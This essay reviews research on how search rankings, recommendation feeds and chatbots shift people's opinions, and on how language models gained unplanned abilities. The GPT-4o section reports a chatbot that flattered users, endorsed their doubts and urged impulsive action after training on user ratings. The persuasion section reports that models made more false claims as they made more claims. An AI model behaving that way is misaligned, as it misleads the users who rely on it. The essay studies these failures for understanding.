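The effect is usually quoted as a larger number. Epstein and Robertson measured "vote manipulation power", defined as

VMP = (x′ − x) / x

where x is the number of people in the biased groups who supported the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ is the number afterwards. Here x is 317 + 384 = 701 and x′ is 489 + 472 = 961, so VMP is 260/701, or 37.1%. But the 260 people who moved were 18.6% of the 1,400 in those groups. VMP is twice as large because only half of the group had supported the favoured candidate to begin with.

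The gap between VMP and the share of all participants who moved is wider with three candidates. The fifth experiment recruited 2,150 Indian voters during the 2014 national election, which they knew and cared about, and found a VMP of 10.6%. In *Watching the watchers*, the computer scientist Katharina Zweig recalculated the result as a share of each whole group and found that between 2% and 4% had moved, depending on the candidate.

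Zweig also traced the claim that biased rankings can shift "20% or more" of undecided voters. The figure comes from the Indian experiment, after Epstein and Robertson removed the 56 people who had moved away from the favoured candidate. They justified this by saying that a search company could avoid showing biased results to such people, but the company would have to identify them in advance. The higher figure of 80% is the VMP for moderate Republicans in the American experiment. The researchers had looked at many subgroups, and doing so will turn up a few extreme results by chance. A later paper from Epstein's group, *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, still says that biased results can shift "between 20% and 80% of undecided voters", although VMP is not a share of undecided voters.

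Zweig is less persuasive when she says that VMP is useless for predicting elections. In a two-candidate race, each switched vote changes the margin by two, so doubling the share of people who switch gives about the right change in the margin. The choice of experiment matters more. Suppose a tenth of voters are undecided and all of them look up the candidates on a biased search engine. Then 1.9% of all votes would switch if these voters responded like the Americans who had never heard of Gillard, but about 0.4% would if they responded like the Indian voters.

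Epstein's group has repeated the basic result several times. Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2018), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, tested 3,600 people in 39 countries and found a VMP of 39.0%. Warning people about the bias reduced it to 22.1%, and a more detailed warning reduced it to 13.8%. Only alternating the results between the candidates removed the effect. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* reports a VMP of 44.1% for an ordinary biased list. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, screened out anyone with strong views and, using a similar measure, found shifts of 25.0% on artificial intelligence, 30.9% on fracking and 17.8% on whether people are born gay.

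*This Is Not What We Ordered* (Draws, Tintarev and colleagues, 2021) reports the most informative independent test. The researchers expected people to give extra weight to what high-ranked pages say. The earlier experiments could not show this, because nearly all the results on the first page favoured one side, so someone who stopped there would have read only that side. The researchers gave 364 people a single page with five results for and five against a claim, such as that zoos should exist, and varied only the order. Attitudes changed by about the same amount whatever the order.

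This result is weaker evidence of a failure to replicate than it appears, because the main test measured how much people's opinions changed and ignored the direction. It could therefore miss the effect of a ranking that made some people more favourable to zoos and others less. In an unplanned analysis of direction, people who saw all five supporting results first became 0.50 points more favourable on a seven-point scale, while people who saw the opposing results first became 0.17 points less favourable. People who opened a larger share of supporting pages also tended to become more supportive. The most likely explanation is that the order of results affects which pages people read, and that reading those pages changes their opinions.

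Epstein and Li call the effect a possible "unforeseen consequence" of search engines, and suggest that algorithms will shift opinions on almost any unsettled question even if nobody intervenes. The experiments support part of this. A search engine has to put something first, and top results that lean one way will influence people who have no view yet. But all of these experiments used rankings that the researchers had made one-sided on purpose, so they can't show how often real rankings lean that far. Studies of Google's results cited by Gauthier and colleagues found little evidence that Google shows people only their own side. The experiments also measured opinions within minutes, before friends, advertisements or the other candidate's supporters could counter the effect.

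### Does YouTube lead viewers to extremes?

YouTube's recommendations raised a different worry, that each video would lead to a slightly more extreme one. In 2020 Manoel Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that many people who commented on far-right channels had earlier commented only on milder ones. This doesn't show that recommendations caused the shift, because viewers could have followed links from other sites or looked for such videos themselves.

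In a 2024 paper, Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues used "counterfactual bots" to separate the two explanations. Each bot first watched the same videos as a real person, so that YouTube would treat it as that person. Some bots then kept copying the person's choices, while others just followed YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots that followed the recommendations watched less partisan material than the people did, and the difference was greatest for heavy viewers of partisan videos. When a bot with a partisan history switched to moderate videos, the sidebar recommendations stopped reflecting that history after about 30 videos.

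Annie Chen and colleagues found a compatible result in 2023 when they recorded what 1,181 Americans watched on YouTube. A small group accounted for most of the viewing of extremist channels, and most of that group had already expressed strong resentment toward women or racial minorities. They usually subscribed to the channels or followed links from elsewhere. YouTube seldom recommended such videos to people who weren't already watching similar ones.

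Muhammad Haroon and colleagues (2023) reported less reassuring results from their audit. They trained 100,000 automated accounts and found that those with right-wing histories got more recommendations from conspiratorial and extremist channels as they followed more recommendations. Such channels never made up more than about 2.5% of the recommendations, but over a third of the accounts encountered at least one. How much this matters depends on how many people click, which researchers can't learn from automated accounts.

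Audits also don't measure whether what people see changes their beliefs. A team that included Naijia Liu tested this with nearly 9,000 participants on a video site built to resemble YouTube. Skewing the recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their opinions.

The bots, browsing records and automated accounts in these studies all came after January 2019, when YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer videos that came close to breaking its rules. The old system may have been worse, but outsiders can no longer test it, so the popular story that YouTube radicalized people in the mid-2010s remains neither confirmed nor refuted.

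### Turning a feed off and turning it on

Guess and colleagues also surveyed the participants in the 2020 Meta experiment about politics. The chronological feed had changed what people saw a good deal, with more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both platforms, and less abuse on Facebook. Yet after three months, their views on issues, feelings about the other party and knowledge of politics were about the same as other participants'. In related experiments, the researchers cut the share of posts from like-minded sources by about a third, or removed reshared posts. Neither change had a detectable effect on people's political attitudes.

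These results do not show that feeds have no effect on politics, though many commentators read them that way. The basic problem is that the participants had been using the algorithmic feed for years. If it had already changed their views, three months without it might not change them back. Another complaint is that Meta had introduced emergency measures against misinformation around the election, so the ordinary feed in the experiment was tamer than usual.

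The experiment on X was able to look for this, because X let users choose between the two feeds. Gauthier and colleagues recruited 4,965 active American users in summer 2023 and paid them to use one feed or the other, chosen at random, for about seven weeks. At the start, 76% were using the algorithmic feed, which is the default, and 24% were using the chronological one. The design therefore contained two experiments:

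| Starting feed | People | Switch tested | Shift in policy and news views (standard deviations, positive means more conservative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronological | 1,206 | Algorithm on | +0.12 |
| Algorithmic | 3,759 | Algorithm off | +0.02, indistinguishable from zero |

A shift of 0.12 would take someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile. On one question, 25% of those who switched to the algorithm said the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who kept the chronological feed. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other party. The lack of any effect from turning the algorithm off does not seem to be due to too little data, since that group was three times as large.

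The researchers also collected the first 100 posts that some participants would see in each feed. The algorithm selected more popular posts, which had nearly five times as many likes on average. Posts from news organizations fell from 27% of the feed to 11%, while posts from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones.

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect lasts because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It shows people posts from accounts they have not chosen. Some people follow those accounts, and the posts then appear in their chronological feeds too. Turning the algorithm off removes its suggestions but leaves the follows in place. The data fit this explanation. People who switched to the algorithm became more likely to follow conservative activists, and their chronological feeds came to contain more posts from conservative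 accounts. People who switched it off did not unfollow accounts in noticeable numbers.

The new follows are a good explanation of why the effect would persist, but they probably do not account for all of the shift. At the end, about 12% of the people who switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account, compared with 8% of those who did not switch. That difference of four percentage points is smaller than the shifts of five to seven points on some of the survey questions, so the new follows would have had to be extraordinarily persuasive to explain those shifts alone. The posts that the algorithm showed directly may have caused much of the change.

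The effect appeared only in the 24%, who were older and better educated than the rest and had gone out of their way to avoid the algorithm. The researchers got the same result after adjusting for the differences they could measure, but they acknowledge that people who want more control over their feeds may also react differently to what they see. And since the algorithm was the default, many of the 24% had probably used it before, so the experiment is not a clean test of first exposure.

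The experiment cannot show whether anyone at X intended this shift, because it tested the feed as a whole and not the reasons for its design. Gauthier and colleagues note that the effects may depend on the owner's preferences, and Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the experiment. But they also cite a study that found Twitter's algorithm already favoured right-wing content after its introduction in 2016, under different owners. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the data scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the shift may be a by-product of ranking for engagement when the most engaging political posts happened to be conservative. If he is right, the same formula could push people leftward on another platform or in another country.

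### Changing the formula

X's own algorithm did not change how people felt about the other party, but a feed designed to change those feelings can. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) showed this without X's help in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. Their browser extension intercepted each participant's feed and used a language model to score the political posts for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence. It flagged posts with at least four of the signs.

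The 1,256 participants used X for ten days in summer 2024, and the extension left their feeds unchanged for the first three. For the next seven, it pushed posts flagged as hostile far down the feed for some people and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they removed nothing. Afterwards, participants rated the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.5 degrees colder.

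Piccardi and colleagues compare this 2.1-degree change to about three years of growth in hostility between American parties. The comparison makes the effect sound more durable than anyone has shown, because participants answered the day after the experiment ended. The margin of error runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. People using the feed with fewer hostile posts also felt less angry and sad, by about four to five points out of 100, but that difference had disappeared by the final survey. The result is convincing because two separate experiments pushed people in opposite directions by similar amounts.

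Neither change measurably affected how long people spent on X or how often they reposted. An earlier test with a fixed feed, *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions* (2023), also reduced hostility without reducing the time people spent reading. A feed's power to hold attention is therefore at least partly separate from its power to make people dislike each other, and a platform could probably reduce hostility without losing much attention.

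A much larger experiment covered the 2024 presidential election. Stafford's *Another algorithm is possible* describes how Jonathan Stray and his team used a browser extension to give volunteers one of five alternative feeds. One added news from varied sources, and another replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties. The experiment had 9,386 participants and ran for six months on three platforms. On average, the new feeds narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and the other party by 1.5 degrees, and reduced hostility on a broader index by 0.03 standard deviations. People spent about 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and about 19 more on X.

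### The size of the effect, and what experiments miss

The results are easier to compare as numbers of people in every thousand:

| What changed | Difference per 1,000 people |
|---|---|
| Facebook showed a message to vote, with friends' faces | 4 more voted |
| Biased search results, real election in India | 20 to 40 moved to the favoured candidate |
| Biased search results, unknown foreign candidates | about 185 moved to the favoured candidate |
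| X's algorithm turned on | 55 more called the Trump investigations unacceptable |
| X's algorithm turned off | no detectable change |

The evidence suggests that rankings and feeds have a modest power to persuade. The effect is greatest when people know and care little about a subject, and it shrinks quickly when they have other sources and have already taken a side. A ranking can only choose among things that other people have written, whereas a chatbot can compose an argument for one reader. None of the evidence shows anything close to the control over voters that Cambridge Analytica advertised. But a shift of a few percent of voters would decide many elections, and a dominant platform can influence all its users at once without its competitors or even the users noticing.

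These figures could still be too low, because experiments on existing users measure only the effect of a change from the feed they already have. A participant who joined at 15 and is now 30 has been exposed for half their life, whether they are in the treatment group or the control group. Slow effects are also hard to extrapolate. Multiplying the seven-week shift on X by seven would give a large figure for a year, but people may adjust, or run out of views that are easy to change. Stray's six-month experiment found no obviously larger effect than Piccardi's one-week experiment, although they tested different feeds.

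Averages can also hide rare but severe effects. If a recommender drew one viewer in a thousand into a violent movement, an experiment with 5,000 people would include about five of them, too few to notice, while a platform with a billion users would have a million.

The largest limitation of these experiments is that they compare groups of users who have different feeds but live in the same society, so they cannot detect a change that reaches both groups. For example, when the Polish party's posts turned negative after Facebook changed its formula, voters heard the harsher message whichever feed they had, and so did people who had never used Facebook.

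## Are language models gaining abilities in the same way?

A language model is a program that predicts how a piece of text will continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models trained further to answer people. The engineers who built the early models took much the same shortcuts as the engineers who built search engines and recommender systems, and their models also gained abilities that nobody had specified. In more recent cases, developers have expected new abilities and sometimes found them before the public did.

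### Why predicting words teaches other skills

In February 2019, the AI company OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained on web pages. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that they wanted pages a person had found worth reading, but that checking pages by hand would have cost too much. They therefore used pages linked from Reddit, a discussion site where users vote on posts, if the link had earned at least three points. This gave them about 8 million documents. People had written those pages for readers, and Reddit's users had voted for what they found interesting or funny. OpenAI thus got both its text and its quality filter from by-product data, much as Google had treated links as votes.

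During training, the model reads a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next word (in practice, often a fragment of a word). The probability of a whole text is the product

p(text) = p(w1) × p(w2 | w1) × … × p(wn | w1, …, wn−1)

where the last term is the probability of the nth word given all the earlier ones. For each word, the model receives a penalty of −log2(p), which is small if it gave a high probability to the word that the author actually wrote. The training program then adjusts the model slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this many times.

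Suppose a customer's review reads "The strap broke after two days and the seller never replied. I am very", and the next word is "disappointed". A model that predicts the next word from "very" alone might give "disappointed" a probability of 0.05, for a penalty of 4.3. A model that also tracks the customer's mood might give it 0.5, for a penalty of 1. Training therefore favours models that track mood, even if no engineer asked for it.

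Language models learn to translate in a similar way. Radford and colleagues found many passages in their data where a writer quoted a French phrase and then gave the English. Predicting the English words well requires some knowledge of French.

"Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners" also gives a more general argument. Ordinary training for translation scores a model only on the words of the translation, while language-model training scores it on every word in the text, including any translation. A model with the best possible score on all text would therefore also have the best possible score on translation, and on any other task that people demonstrate in writing. But real models never reach the best possible score, and in preliminary experiments this kind of learning was much slower than direct training. The argument explains why skills can appear, but it doesn't predict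 which ones will appear in a model of a given size.

### The early surprises

OpenAI had found an example two years before GPT-2. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon product reviews. The model summarized whatever it had read so far in 4,096 numbers, and one of these turned out to track whether the review was favourable. Using that number alone, the researchers correctly classified 92.3% of a standard collection of film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 92.9% using all 4,096. When they fixed the number at a positive or negative value, the model mostly wrote reviews to match.

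OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017) reports that the team was "very surprised" by this, but the surprise was fairly narrow. The researchers had chosen product reviews in order to learn a representation of sentiment as a side effect of prediction. They had not expected the model to store nearly all of it in a single number that people could interpret.

Radford and colleagues speculated that a large enough model would learn tasks from demonstrations in ordinary text, and they tested this with GPT-2. It matched or beat three of four older systems at answering questions about a document, without using the more than 127,000 training examples available for the task. Its translations and summaries were well behind those of specialized systems. The researchers had collected varied text because they did not want to assume which tasks the model would perform, so they were planning for general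 ability but not for most of the particular skills.

OpenAI at first withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce fake news and spam. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) also warned that research on synthetic text, images and sound might give malicious actors "as-yet-unanticipated capabilities". The company released larger versions in stages, and released the full model later that year.

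*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) described GPT-3, which had 175 billion adjustable numbers, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. Its most useful ability was learning a task from a few examples in the prompt, the text a user gives the model. For instance, given the prompt "dog, chien; house, maison; book", the model can continue with "livre" without further training. This ability improved greatly with model size. Researchers still dispute whether such abilities appear suddenly or only seem to, but by 2020 OpenAI was testing for them on purpose.

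Companies have since added a second phase, called post-training. Engineers first train the model to imitate good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, one or more reward signals rate them, and a program adjusts the model to make highly rated answers more likely. Each reward signal is a new proxy objective. Companies keep most of the details secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether a company trained for an ability or it arose as a side effect.

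### The security skills of Claude Mythos Preview

The main uncertainty about Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026, is whether it gained its abilities in the same way. Anthropic decided not to offer it to the public, largely because of its skill at finding flaws in software and developing exploits, which are ways to take advantage of those flaws. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write on the company's behalf, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." They attribute the skills to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements make the model better at repairing flaws.

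In one test, Anthropic's researchers had models try to exploit a set of flaws in the Firefox browser that its makers had since fixed. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced them 181 times. Company engineers with no security training also got working exploits from Mythos Preview.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in an impressive result, so outside measurements are valuable. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has tested models' security skills since 2023. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. The institute also ran a 32-step simulation of an attack on a company's network, which it estimated would take a human expert 20 hours.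 Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The institute concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once someone had given it access, but could not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. In April the model failed a second simulation, of an industrial system, but it later completed that simulation in three of ten attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a June review of the public evidence.

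These tests measure what the model can do, not how it gained the ability. A rival explanation is that Anthropic trained it directly on security tasks. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning because a program can easily check whether an attempt succeeded. Anthropic also had years of experience building security tests, which it could have adapted into training exercises. When one skill improves much faster than the others, the usual cause is training aimed at that skill. This explanation is an inference from the pattern of results, since nobody outside the company has seen the training data.

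The pattern also fits Anthropic's explanation. The *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview combines scores from many kinds of test into a single index of ability. The index had recently risen 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the calculation divides the two periods. If general ability jumped, that could explain a jump in security skills without a separate cause. But the index relies mostly on Anthropic's internal tests, and its error bars for Mythos Preview are large.

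Epoch AI combined about 15 security tests and found that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in developing exploits, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. Epoch could not tell how much the ability to find flaws had changed. In May, reports of serious flaws from 21 large organizations were 262% above their 2025 level, but Anthropic had just given its partners up to $100 million in credits to look for them. The model found only one minor flaw for the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software. Targeted training could explain why the clearest gain was in developing exploits, but so could the lack of a good test for finding flaws.

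Anthropic's direct statement is the best evidence available, but the word "explicitly" does not rule out indirect training, such as security problems included in general programming exercises. The company could settle most of the question by publishing how much of the model's training concerned security. If it had designed exercises to improve these skills, the skills would count as planned.

Even by Anthropic's account, the skills were not a complete surprise, though the size of the jump may have been. The company routinely tests its models for these skills, and had written a month earlier that Opus 4.6 was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Early signs during training suggested that Mythos Preview would be very capable in general, so Anthropic held a 24-hour safety review before letting its staff use an early version widely on 24 February.

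### How user ratings made GPT-4o flatter people

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made the chatbot sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI had noticed that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. It began restoring the old version on 28 April.

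OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

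Suppose a user proposes a bad business plan, and the model can give a frank answer or a flattering one.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 20% | Total if ratings count for 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Flattering | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.75 |

Raising the weight from the lower value to the higher one makes training favour the flattering answer instead of the frank one, even if nobody rewards flattery itself.

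This closely resembles what happened at YouTube and Facebook, which used a measure of users' immediate reactions as a proxy for what was good for them. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI also blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Pressing a thumbs-up is more deliberate than lingering on a video, but the person is still judging one answer, not asking for a more agreeable chatbot.

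OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, and the company's published guidelines instructed its models to avoid it. Before the launch, some expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no specific test for flattery, its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI launched the update based on that trial and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor check because it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training. If people reward flattery with a thumbs-up, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

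Flattery is a tendency more than a capability, since few people set out to use a chatbot for it. The underlying capability is winning users' approval. OpenAI wanted its model to please people, but not by telling them they were right. The flattery was therefore unintended, though at least some people at the company had foreseen the risk. OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and hasn't published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

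### What makes a chatbot persuasive?

Winning users' approval is different from persuading them, and a chatbot that always agreed with its users would change few minds. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) describes the largest set of experiments on how chatbots persuade, with 76,977 British adults and 19 models. The researchers told the models which way to argue. Each participant rated a political statement from 0 to 100, chatted with a model for about nine minutes on average, then rated the statement again. The researchers compared these final ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

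The conversations typically moved opinions by about nine points on the rating scale, a figure that can't be compared with the shares of voters who changed sides in the experiments on search results. Chatting was 41 to 52% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message by the same model. A month later, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

The researchers then measured what made the models more persuasive:

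| Change | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the initial training | 1.59 |
| OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |
| A second model picking the most persuasive replies, for open models | 2.32 |
| The same method, for commercial models | 0.63 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, not just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Giving the model information about the person | 0.43 |

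The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in their post-training. If each tenfold increase in computing adds 1.59 points, a company would need about 160 times as much computing to gain the same 3.50 points from scale alone. The study had no information about what OpenAI changed, so it cannot show whether the company wanted a more persuasive model. A company could easily make a model more persuasive by accident, for example by rewarding detailed answers.

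Personalization added little, as it had in the studies of advertising that followed Cambridge Analytica. The amount of information mattered much more. Across the eight strategies the researchers gave the models, those that produced more checkable claims tended to be more persuasive, by about 0.3 points per additional claim.

As models made more claims, they also made more false ones. When the March version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The errors do not seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The inaccuracy was apparently a side effect of making so many claims.

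Whether asking for information helps may depend on the model. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that it gave no overall advantage but did help Claude Sonnet 4. The paper also found that newer models were more persuasive than real campaign advertisements, while older models had only matched them.

Newer models can also be more persuasive than skilled people. For *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, let them choose the topics and paid them to prepare. In text chats, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models moved them by 4.6 points more. Many of the debaters then practised against the AI and studied its answers to their own past conversations, but the models still led by 4.1 points.

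The debaters averaged 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost at once. When the researchers held the AI to similar lengths and delays, it did no better than the coached debaters. Its advantage therefore seems to come mainly from supplying more material in the same time. In another experiment, the AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to charity.

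The participants in these studies had agreed to debate policy with a chatbot for ten minutes, which most people don't do, and this limits what the results imply for elections. But the models were mostly general assistants, which suggests that they became persuasive as they gained the ability to explain things. Persuasiveness is also easy to develop on purpose. Picking the most persuasive replies raised a small free model from about six points to nine, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. According to Hackenburg and colleagues, political campaigns and covert influence operations are reportedly already using AI to chat with voters.

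### Where the comparison with platforms holds and where it fails

The three cases differ most in who noticed the ability and when:

| Stage | Mythos Preview's security skills | GPT-4o's flattery | Chatbots' persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built for one aim | General ability, including coding | A more helpful and likeable assistant | General assistance |
| Ability present | By early April 2026 | Before launch in April 2025 | By December 2024 at the latest |
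| Ability noticed | By the company, before release | Vaguely by testers, clearly within days of launch | By outside researchers, after release |
| Ability deliberately developed | Disputed for training; used for defence from April 2026 | No, OpenAI withdrew the update | By researchers, and reportedly by campaigns |

By-product data and proxy objectives both carry over from the older pattern. By-product data still supplies much of the training text, although Anthropic's mix for Mythos Preview also included private datasets and text written by other models. Website owners can ask Anthropic not to crawl their sites, but, as with Facebook Likes, one person's refusal hardly changes what the model learns. The proxy objectives range from predicting the next word to collecting thumbs-up ratings.

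A language model has most of its abilities by the time its training ends, so its developer can examine them before anyone outside has access. Anthropic found Mythos Preview's skills this way, whereas Strava learned from a student on Twitter that its map exposed military bases. A search engine could not learn from clicks until people were using it, so nobody could have tested for that knowledge before launch. Language models become more like search engines in this respect when companies feed users' ratings back into training, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

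Developers also now expect general gains, which the builders of the first search engines and social networks had less reason to expect. Anthropic and OpenAI test new models for dangerous skills because they assume that a more capable model may have more of them. But a test covers only what someone has thought of, and OpenAI had not built one for flattery. Tests can also become too easy. Mythos Preview solved every problem Anthropic gave it from one standard set of security challenges, so its score no longer showed the limits of its ability. The AI Security Institute found that the model's performance was still improving at the maximum amount of computing the tests allowed.

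Finally, a developer can withhold a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 and Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Anthropic's safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview. The company gave more than 40 organizations access so that they could repair their software first, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks*. Google and Facebook had no similar chance to withhold their systems, because the systems gained these abilities while millions of people were already relying on them.

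However, withholding a model mostly delays the spread of its abilities. By the time OpenAI released the full GPT-2, others had released larger models. Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team that tests for such dangers, told Axios that he expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within six to 18 months. An ability like persuasion is also much harder to withhold. A chatbot persuades people largely by quickly giving them a lot of relevant information, which is also why they find it useful, so a company could hardly remove its ability to persuade and still have a product people would buy.

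## Who saw these capabilities coming, and what did they miss?

Between 1971 and 2001, several writers described the competition for attention, the influence of advertisers on search and the sorting of people into like-minded groups, all well before the evidence was available. The common claim that nobody foresaw what search engines and social networks would be able to do is therefore only partly true. These writers were often wrong about how the changes would happen, and their best-known warnings did not cover software that infers private facts from clicks.

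### Scarce attention

In a talk published in 1971, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon discussed how organizations should cope with cheap information. He argued that information uses up the attention of the people who receive it, so attention becomes scarce when information is plentiful, just as lettuce becomes scarce when rabbits multiply. Conversable Economist's *Economics of Information Overload* (2015) quotes his conclusion that recipients bear most of the cost of information. Simon suggested that his friends work out what their newspaper cost them, including the time they spent reading it.

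Simon's design rule was that a computer or a new department saves attention only if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks". He gave the example of a foreign ministry that broke this rule by replacing its overloaded teletypes with much faster printers, apparently without asking whether anyone could read the extra messages.

Recommender systems match half of this advice. YouTube's software reduces millions of videos to a handful, as Simon wanted. But he wanted filters to reduce the time people spend receiving information, and YouTube trained its filter to increase that time. Simon was thinking of managers, whose employers pay for their time and have a reason to save it. A company that sells advertising earns more when people stay longer. He also trusted common sense to protect people from the worst of their information environment, and quoted his father's rule, "Never sign in the presence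 of a salesman." People can follow that rule by waiting for the salesman to leave, but a feed remains available.

The economist Martin Shubik, who spoke in the same session, was more worried. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, quotes him asking what the first great demagogue of television and time-sharing (many people using one computer at once) would look like. Shubik also asked whether isolated people at consoles, spread over a large area, might make a more efficient mob than a crowd. This sounds a lot like online harassment campaigns, but he only posed it as a question and gave no mechanism or date.

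### Who pays for search

In an appendix to their 1998 paper on Google, Brin and Page wrote that they expected search engines funded by advertising to be "inherently biased towards the advertisers". For the query "cellular phone", one of their prototype's top results was a study of how phones distract drivers, and they doubted that an engine paid by phone companies could justify showing it. They also noticed that a major engine did not return a large airline's homepage for a search on the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement on that query, which a better engine would have made unnecessary. They argued that, in general, people need fewer advertisements when search results are better.

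In 1998, Sergey Brin and Larry Page thought blatant bias in search results would fail. The search engine OpenText had reportedly sold top places in its results, and the resulting uproar ruined it. But they thought hardly anyone would notice if an engine slightly raised the scores of friendly companies and slightly lowered those of competitors. As a remedy, they proposed a competitive, transparent search engine run by academics.

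By 2000 Google was selling advertisements. In *For What It's Worth*, Battelle (2007) reread the appendix and remarked on the growing number of advertisements in Google's results. However, Google labelled them and did not sell places in its ordinary results, which OpenText had reportedly done. The subtler bias did appear in another form, one that benefited Google rather than an advertiser. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google for promoting its own shopping service and demoting rival ones. It is hard to say whether advertising also made the ordinary results worse, since nobody can compare Google with a version that never sold advertisements.

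Introna and Nissenbaum, in *Shaping the web* (2007, first published in 2000), argued more broadly that search engines systematically exclude some sites and favour others, sometimes by design and sometimes by accident. They doubted that competition would correct this, because they expected searchers to click the first useful result and stop looking. They predicted that a market in search would pander to mass taste, and called for public oversight and for companies to disclose their ranking methods.

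Ten years later, Granka (2010) checked these claims in *The Politics of Search* and found that search had developed without either remedy. Granka, who worked for Google, rejected much of the original argument. When experiments reversed the order of results, people spent longer evaluating them and clicked on lower-ranked ones, so they were not blindly choosing the top result. More than 60% of searchers used more than one engine. Full disclosure would mostly have helped spammers. She conceded that a few sites received most of the web's traffic, but argued that each query is its own market, in which an obscure site can still do well.

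Her evidence shows that people notice irrelevant results, but they may not notice slanted ones. In Epstein's experiments, every page was about the right election, and few people noticed the slant. Her confidence in competition also looks less justified now, because a court held in 2024 that Google had unlawfully maintained a monopoly. That ruling makes Introna and Nissenbaum look more accurate on competition than they did in 2010. Their claim about mass taste is harder to test. *Does Google shape what we know?* objects that it is unclear what search engines bias people towards, apart from what those people already prefer and Google's wish for a larger audience.

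### Fragmentation

People worried that electronic media would divide the public before the web became popular. *The Future of the Mass Audience* (Neuman, 1991) summarized a five-year study with planners at American television networks and newspapers. Some analysts already expected people to filter their news in advance.

Van Alstyne and Brynjolfsson (1997), in *Electronic Communities*, a paper they had first presented in 1996, turned this worry into a mathematical model. Each person can keep up with only a limited number of contacts. In a town, neighbours with mixed interests fill those places, but online a person can fill them with anyone. The model describes what a person knows as a list of amounts, P, with one number for each topic. The similarity between persons i and j is

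S = (Pi · Pj) / (|Pi| × |Pj|)

which is 1 if they know the same topics in the same proportions and 0 if they have no topic in common. (The dot means multiplying the two lists topic by topic and adding the results, and |P| is the length of the list as a vector.)

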